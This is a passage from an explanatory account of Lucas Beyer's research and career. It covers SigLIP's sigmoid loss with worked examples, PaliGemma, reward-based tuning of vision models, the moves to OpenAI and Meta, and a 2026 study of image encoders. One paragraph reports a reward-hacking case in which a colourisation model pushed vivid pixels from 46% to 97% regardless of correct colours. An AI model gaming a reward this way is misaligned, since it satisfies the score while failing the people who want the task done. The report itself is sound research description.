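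Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, turned this multiple-choice question into a series of yes-or-no questions. (Zhai and Beyer contributed equally.) Their method, SigLIP, asks of every picture and every caption whether the two belong together:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch, and $b$ is a second learned number. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign on $b$. This version follows the paper's code.)

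Take a batch with a picture of a dog, a picture of a cat and their two captions, and suppose the similarities are these:

| | Dog caption | Cat caption |
|---|---|---|
| Dog picture | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cat picture | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Let $t$ be 20 and $b$ be −10. With the softmax loss, the dog picture scores 12 with its own caption and 8 with the cat caption, which gives the right caption a probability of 0.98. The cat caption scores 10 with its own picture and 8 with the dog picture, which gives the right picture a probability of 0.88. In the other two choices, the right match has a probability close to 1, and the total loss is only 0.04.

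The sigmoid loss treats each cell of the table separately. The dog pair scores $20\times0.6-10=2$, which gives a 0.88 probability that the two match. The probability is 0.12 for the dog picture with the cat caption and nearly zero for the cat picture with the dog caption. For the cat pair it is exactly 0.5, which accounts for most of the loss of 0.47. The softmax loss only required the cat pair's similarity to be higher than the alternatives, but the sigmoid loss also requires it to be high in itself.

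Adding a third pair to the batch changes every softmax probability, because each sum in the formula gains a term. The four existing sigmoid probabilities stay the same, and the new pair adds five more.

The starting value of $b$ matters because nearly all the possible pairings in a batch are mismatches. A batch of 16,384 pairs has 268 million of them. Training starts with $t$ at 10 and $b$ at −10, so the network initially predicts that almost nothing matches and doesn't have to learn this in its first steps. In a small test, this setting gave 63.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 61.7% when $b$ started at zero.

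### Memory and batch size

Large batches have to be spread over many chips. The standard softmax method collects the embeddings from all the chips and builds the full table of similarities, which grows with the square of the batch size. With the sigmoid loss, the chips can compute the table in pieces. If three chips hold four pairs each, each chip compares its four pictures with its four captions, adds up the loss, and passes the captions to the next chip. After three rounds, every picture has been compared with every caption. The full table has 144 entries, but no chip holds more than 16 at a time. Four TPUv4 chips could fit batches of 4,096 pairs with SigLIP and 2,048 with the softmax loss.

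With this method, Zhai and colleagues tested the common belief that contrastive training needs enormous batches. They used a frozen image network, as in LiT, and tried batches from 512 to one million pairs. The sigmoid loss was clearly better below about 16,000 pairs, but the softmax loss caught up above that, and both had nearly levelled off at 32,000. When the team trained the image and text networks from scratch, SigLIP did best at 32,000 pairs. The softmax version did best at 98,000 but still didn't beat SigLIP, and both versions got worse at 307,000.

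The team also tried leaving out most of the mismatched pairs. Keeping only the hardest ones barely reduced accuracy, but keeping only the easiest ones failed entirely. Beyer had found something similar in Aachen, where a model trained with the triplet loss stopped learning once it had solved the easy cases.

For the released models, the team trained on 40 billion examples. These are zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet, compared with CLIP and two later projects that build on it:

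| Image network | Patches | CLIP | OpenCLIP | EVA-CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 196 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| Large | 256 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 80.5 |

A SigLIP model with a 400-million-weight image network, whose proportions the group had optimised in a separate study, reached 83.2%. The best EVA-CLIP model scored 82.0% with five billion weights, but it divided each image into 256 patches, while SigLIP used 729. SigLIP was also trained on Google's private data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss. In the team's controlled comparison on the same data, the sigmoid loss was only slightly better at its best batch size, and its more certain advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources.

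Training on four chips with a frozen image network reached 79.7% in one day, or 84.5% in two days with a larger frozen network. These times exclude the earlier training of the image networks. Trained from scratch on 32 chips, SigLIP reached 73.4% in five days, whereas CLIP had taken about ten days on 256 cores of an older type.

The main SigLIP models learned only from images paired with English text. Filtering out other languages is a common way to clean up web data, but Pouget, Beyer and colleagues argued in *No Filter* (2024) that it harms models' grasp of other cultures. ImageNet can miss this kind of damage. In SigLIP's multilingual experiments, increasing the batch from 32,000 to 240,000 pairs barely changed ImageNet accuracy (73.2% to 73.1%), but the score for finding pictures from Chinese captions fell from 32.5 to 23.7.

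### PaLI and PaliGemma

SigLIP can match pictures with text but can't write text, so the group attached image networks to language models. PaLI, from 2022, was a Google project with Beyer among its many authors. According to its abstract, it reused separately pretrained image and language models and trained them together on 10 billion images with text in over 100 languages. The first version had up to 17 billion weights, and its successor PaLI-X had 55 billion. PaLI-3 switched to a SigLIP image network and more carefully chosen data, and matched PaLI-X on most tests with 5 billion weights.

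Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, continued in this direction with an open model of just under 3 billion weights. It joins the 400-million-weight SigLIP image network to Gemma-2B, one of Google's small open language models. It works as follows:

1. SigLIP turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 embeddings, one per patch.
2. A single learned matrix converts them to the length that Gemma uses for its words. A more complicated connection brought no benefit (77.1 points on average, against 77.2).
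3. Gemma receives these embeddings, followed by the user's instruction, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The tokens of the picture and the instruction can all draw information from one another, so the instruction can affect how the model processes the picture. Each token of the answer can use only what comes before it. The team also added 1,024 tokens for positions in the picture, which let the model output the coordinates of a box around an object.

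Training has four stages. Stage 0 is the separate pretraining of SigLIP and Gemma, and the team used the already pretrained models. In Stage 1, the team trained the combined model on one billion examples of tasks such as captioning, reading text, answering questions and finding objects, which took just under three days on 256 chips. Stage 2 raises the resolution to 448 pixels for 50 million examples, then to 896 for another 10 million. Stage 3 fine-tunes the model on the user's chosen task.

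Most groups froze the image network in Stage 1, since LiT had shown that training it alongside text could damage it. Beyer's team trained all of PaliGemma, but raised the image network's learning rate slowly so that the language model, which had not yet adjusted to images, wouldn't damage it. They chose to train the image network because a 2023 study by Tschannen, Beyer and others had found that image networks trained to provide input to a captioning model learned about objects' positions and relations, which contrastive training tends to miss. Unfreezing it made no difference to PaliGemma's average score after fine-tuning, but improved the model's predictions during pretraining on tasks that require spatial understanding.

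The team fine-tuned PaliGemma on almost 40 tasks, including satellite pictures, diagrams and short videos. They removed near-duplicates of the test pictures from the pretraining data, a precaution the group had already taken with BiT. Some results, on each task's own scale:

| Task | 224 pixels | 448 pixels | 896 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 83.2 | 85.6 | – |
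| Questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) | 55.5 | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| Questions about documents (DocVQA) | 43.7 | 78.0 | 84.8 |
| Questions about infographics (InfoVQA) | 28.5 | 40.5 | 47.8 |

Higher resolution helps PaliGemma most on tasks that require reading text in images. To find out why, the team shrank images to 224 pixels and enlarged them again to 448, which adds patches but no detail. This gave about half the improvement, so the rest comes from the extra detail. PaliGemma also illustrates the point of *The Efficiency Misnomer*, that parameter count alone can be a misleading measure of efficiency. Its three versions have nearly the same number of parameters but process 256, 1,024 and 4,096 image embeddings.

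Beyer and colleagues report that PaliGemma's performance is comparable to that of PaLI-X, a model about twenty times larger. On MMVP, a test with pairs of easily confused pictures, PaliGemma scored 47.3%, against 38.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4V and 40.7% for Google's Gemini. PaliGemma is a base model that needs fine-tuning, and the version in this test had already been fine-tuned on another set of questions about pictures, so the result doesn't make it a better general assistant. Fine-tuning takes fairly little data. With 256 examples, most tasks came within 20% of their score with the full dataset.

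The team also removed SigLIP and fed raw image patches to Gemma. This model performed clearly worse, but it kept improving with longer training. SigLIP had already been trained on 40 billion image-text pairs, while the model without it was trained on at most one billion images, so the experiment does not settle whether a separate image network is necessary in the long run.

### Training with rewards

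PaliGemma learns by imitating example answers, which isn't always the same as being good at the task. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, had added a second step, borrowed from work on language models. Beyer was a co-author. After the usual training, the network produces two outputs for a picture, and a program gives each a reward. If the first gets 5 and the second gets 3, training makes the first more likely, in proportion to the difference of 2. The method rests on the identity

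$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

where $x$ is the picture, $y$ the output, $R$ the reward and $\theta$ the network's weights. The right-hand side requires only the value of the reward, so the reward can be any score, even a person's opinion.

For object detection, the reward was the number of objects found minus a penalty for duplicates. This reward and a separate step that trained the network to estimate its own confidence raised the standard detection score from 39.2 to 54.3. Pix2seq, a similar network of the same size that relied on several hand-designed tricks, had reached 47.1. On panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or a background region, the score rose from 43.1 to 46.1.

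Pinto and colleagues warn about reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward without doing what people want. Their experiment with colouring black-and-white photographs shows how this could happen. They rewarded vivid and varied colours, and the share of vivid pixels rose from 46% to 97%. The pictures look livelier, but the reward did not depend on whether the colours were right.

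### SigLIP 2 and PaliGemma 2

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced improved versions of the group's image networks in February 2025, two months after Beyer had left Google. Beyer and Zhai are among the core contributors, with a note that they did the work while at Google DeepMind. The new models outperform the old ones at every size in zero-shot classification, in matching images with text, and when used as the image network of a vision-language model. They are also much better at locating objects, which had been a weakness of contrastive training. Some versions keep an image's original proportions, whereas PaliGemma resized every image to a square. A more varied training mix and steps to reduce bias improved the models' handling of languages other than English and their fairness, the area that *No Filter* had criticised.

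*PaliGemma 2* (December 2024) kept the original SigLIP network and combined it with larger language models, for totals of 3, 10 and 28 billion parameters. The extra size helped only modestly. On questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, the three sizes scored 76.7, 78.0 and 78.8 at their best settings. On describing buttons and other controls in phone apps, the 10-billion-parameter model did best, scoring 150.9, compared with 142.3 for the smallest and 147.6 for the largest.

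## OpenAI's Zürich office and Meta, December 2024 to the present

On 3 December 2024, OpenAI told staff in a memo that it had hired Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov from Google DeepMind and would open an office in Zürich. *Wired* reported on the memo, and OpenAI announced the hires publicly the next day. According to *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich*, a notice from the region's business promotion agency, Greater Zurich Area, the memo put the three in charge of the new office. The office was OpenAI's fifth in Europe, after Dublin, London, Paris and Brussels.

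The office was to start with multimodal research. An update to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work* quotes OpenAI's aim of building systems that "understand and combine different types of information like text, images, and sound". Beyer had co-led much the same work at Google, except for the sound.

Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov stayed at OpenAI for less than seven months, and it is unclear what they worked on. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI described o3 as especially strong at analysing images, charts and graphics. The timing alone doesn't show that Beyer worked on o3, though image analysis is close to his field. On his homepage, he calls himself a co-founder of the Zürich office, together with Zhai and Kolesnikov, and adds that this "made some news".

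### The move to Meta

In June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting researchers to work on "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his brother that Meta was offering packages worth more than $100 million to OpenAI's staff, and that none of the best people had accepted so far.

On 25 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had hired all three founders of the Zürich office, and OpenAI confirmed that they had left. Beyer confirmed the move on X the next day and wrote "no, we did not get 100M sign-on, that's fake news", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*. He also said he would stay in Zürich.

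The Decoder points out that Altman hadn't linked his figure to the hiring of the three researchers, though many readers did. Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025) likewise reports the claim as one about Meta's offers to OpenAI staff in general. Beyer's denial covers only a $100 million signing bonus, not his other pay from Meta.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was wrongly suggesting that Meta made such offers to everyone. TechCrunch thought a very senior leader could conceivably receive about $100 million over four years, because most of Meta's named officers had earned between $20 million and nearly $24 million a year, or up to about $96 million over four years. This is a guess about senior executives, and Beyer's own pay is not public.

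Days later, Zuckerberg reorganised all of Meta's AI work (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Fortune). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, heads the new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

### Muse and Beyer's present role

The division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as a "natively multimodal reasoning model" that can use software tools, work through a problem visually and coordinate several AI agents. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, published on 9 July, reports improvements in coding, operating a computer and understanding images. By October, Meta had also launched Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg recalled in a podcast interview about it, Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), that at the end of 2025 the company had decided to spend $100 billion or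 more before seeing the models.

Beyer works in the field these models depend on and discussed them in posts as late as September 2026. It is unclear what part, if any, he had in building them.

In May 2026, ETH Zürich announced a lecture by Beyer, "Vision in the Age of LLMs", and gave his affiliation as Meta Superintelligence Labs. A copy of his homepage from April 2026 still lists OpenAI as his latest post, but the page was out of date, as he had confirmed his move to Meta ten months earlier.

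The latest evidence is *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a research paper dated 12 November 2026. It lists Beyer eighth among twelve authors from New York University and Meta FAIR, the company's long-standing research laboratory. This fits with the lecture announcement, because the 2025 reorganisation placed FAIR inside Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zhai and Kolesnikov, who joined Meta with Beyer, are not listed, but their absence from one paper is no sign that they have left.

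### Does a vision-language model need an image network?

The paper takes up a question that the PaliGemma experiment without SigLIP had left open, because SigLIP's long earlier training made that comparison lopsided.

By 2026, many developers of such models still attached a pretrained image network to a language model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3's image network from scratch together with the language model. Other models, including Google's Gemma 4, had no image network and fed the patches almost directly into the language model.

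A model with a pretrained image network differs from one without in three ways. The network has already learned from images, it has weights used only for images, and it processes each image before the image is combined with text. To find out which of these differences matter, Brown and colleagues trained every part of every model themselves on the same data, using image networks with the same design and 400 million weights.

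They also had to decide what counts as equal effort. If researchers count only the joint training of the two parts, a pretrained image network gets its earlier training for free. The team therefore compared models by lifetime compute:

$$C_{\text{lifetime}}=\sum_{s\in S}C_s$$

where $C_s$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training stage $s$, and $S$ contains every stage except a last round of fine-tuning for the tests. If pretraining the image network takes 15% of the budget, only 85% remains for training the whole model. The question of how to compare models fairly had occupied Beyer since *The Efficiency Misnomer*, and he returned to it in posts in 2026 about comparing models by compute or running time.

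Pretraining the image network separately turned out to be unnecessary. The researchers pretrained image networks in four ways, including contrastive training like that used for CLIP and SigLIP, and joined each to a language model with 1.7 billion weights. When pretraining took 7.4% or 15% of the training budget, the results were about as good as with an image network trained from scratch. At 60%, they were clearly worse because too little of the budget was left for training the two parts together.

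Most developers can download a pretrained image network instead of training one, so the team also tested leaving pretraining out of the count and making it more than six times longer. The image network's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the finished models did not get better at answering questions about pictures. The best of them had the shortest pretraining, and a model whose image network started from scratch matched it. Beyer had already helped to show in 2020 that small gains on ImageNet can mean little.

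In practice, developers also tend to start with a finished language model, so the researchers trained one on a trillion tokens of text and then added pictures. The pretrained image network did worse than the one trained from scratch, mostly on questions about fine visual detail, even though the comparison did not count the compute used to pretrain it. The researchers suspect, but have not directly tested, that contrastive training misses such detail and that a language model that already relies on text is slow to correct this.

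In a related experiment, the model received the same number of image-text examples, but only after spending between a quarter and three quarters of its training on text alone. This delay clearly lowered its scores on questions about pictures.

### Where the image weights belong

Weights reserved for pictures did make a difference. The table compares models built on the 1.7-billion-weight language model and trained with equal lifetime compute. Every design except the plain one without an image network has about 400 million extra weights. The scores are percentages. The first column averages 16 tests with questions about pictures, the second covers the ones among these 16 that involve reading text or charts, and the third averages 12 language-only tests.

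| Design | Questions about pictures | Reading text and charts | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network trained from scratch | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
| No image network | 39.0 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
| No image network, wider language model | 38.6 | 29.3 | 51.3 |
| Image-only weights in layers 1–8 | 45.0 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| Image-only weights in layers 21–28 | 35.1 | 23.3 | 49.8 |
| Extra weights in layers 1–8, shared with text | 42.3 | 30.8 | 51.2 |

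Without an image network, the model lost more than five points on pictures and 13 on reading text and charts. Widening the language model to give it as many weights as the model with an image network didn't help overall. In further experiments, with language models from 0.6 to 6.4 billion weights, the design without an image network needed about three times as much compute to match the design with one.

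The fourth row is the most interesting one. It has no separate image network, but Brown and colleagues put the same number of image-only weights inside the first eight of the language model's 28 layers. Alongside $F$, the small network that follows attention in every transformer layer, the researchers gave these eight layers a second one, $\Delta F$, which works only on image patches:

$$h_i'=h_i+F(N(h_i))+m_i\,\Delta F(N(h_i))$$

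Here $h_i$ is the list of numbers for item $i$, $N$ rescales it, and $m_i$ is 1 for an image patch and 0 for a piece of text. Suppose one number in the list is 3, the shared network adds 2 and the image-only network adds 0.5. The result is 5.5 for a patch and 5 for a piece of text. At the start of training, the image-only network $\Delta F$ adds nothing, so the layer processes patches and text in the same way and gradually learns to process them differently.

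This design scored 45.0, compared with 44.4 for the separate image network. The researchers treat differences of up to a point as a tie. Putting the same extra weights in the last eight layers made the model worse than having none. Spreading them evenly over all the layers gave 39.4. When text could also use the extra weights in the first eight layers, the score fell to 42.3, and doubling the training did not close the gap.

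The team attributes this to patches needing special treatment while they are still close to raw pixels. Measurements inside the models give this explanation some support. When the first eight layers have image-only weights, most of the change to the patches happens in those layers. Without image-only weights, the shared layers keep changing the patches until about layer 13.

A version that also has image-only weights in the attention step did about as well with the smaller language model and slightly better with one of 4 billion weights. The researchers compared it with an older design that copies whole layers of the language model for images. Copying just the first eight layers worked well, but copying all of them added 3.5 times as many image-only weights and made the results worse.

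Putting the image weights inside the language model also saves time, because a separate image network has to finish processing a picture before the language model can start. On one Nvidia H200 chip with 16 requests running at once, the models with built-in image weights produced their first token clearly sooner than those with a separate image network. The models without any image weights were even faster, but less accurate.

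### How far the result reaches

Shukor and colleagues (2025) had found that models without an image network do as well as those with one, or slightly better. Brown and colleagues blame two choices in that study. The image network's learning rate was low, so it may have learned too slowly, and the study compared models by their average loss over text and pictures, where the text masked the difference. The second point is persuasive, since Brown and colleagues' own models also differ little on language but a lot on pictures.

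One of their experiments complicates the conclusion. They replaced the simple step that turns patches into embeddings with a small four-layer network, which has about a tenth as many weights as the image network. With pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, it did badly, scoring 35.9. When it compressed pictures of 640 by 640 pixels into the same number of embeddings, 256, it matched the image network. So a model may need far fewer image-only weights if it gets more detailed pictures. Most of their training used small pictures, and they leave higher resolutions to future work.

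Outside Meta, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab released its model Inkling without an image network ("encoder-free"), but gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, an image network with 292 million weights. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model for personal devices, still has a pretrained image network that its developers kept frozen, so not all Muse models follow the paper's recommendations.

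Beyer's earlier SigLIP and PaliGemma both relied on training the image network first, but this paper suggests that a developer starting from nothing could skip that stage. However, the researchers pretrained their image networks on the same pictures that the whole model saw later. They say a released network trained on additional data might still help, and SigLIP 2, with its 40 billion examples, is such a network. The paper also doesn't test SigLIP's uses outside vision-language models, such as zero-shot classification.

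A smaller reason for caution about the comparison between designs is that the researchers chose the mixture of 70% text and 30% image-text data using the model with an image network trained from scratch. Another mixture might have suited the other designs better. This seems unlikely to explain a threefold difference in compute, but it could matter for the closer results.

### Statements on safety

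Beyer's public statements are mostly about how to train and compare models, and few concern AI risk or regulation. In early 2025, refusals by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek prompted him to write a note on safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to turn down certain requests. This comment on one training method doesn't show how dangerous he thinks AI is or whether he wants governments to regulate it.
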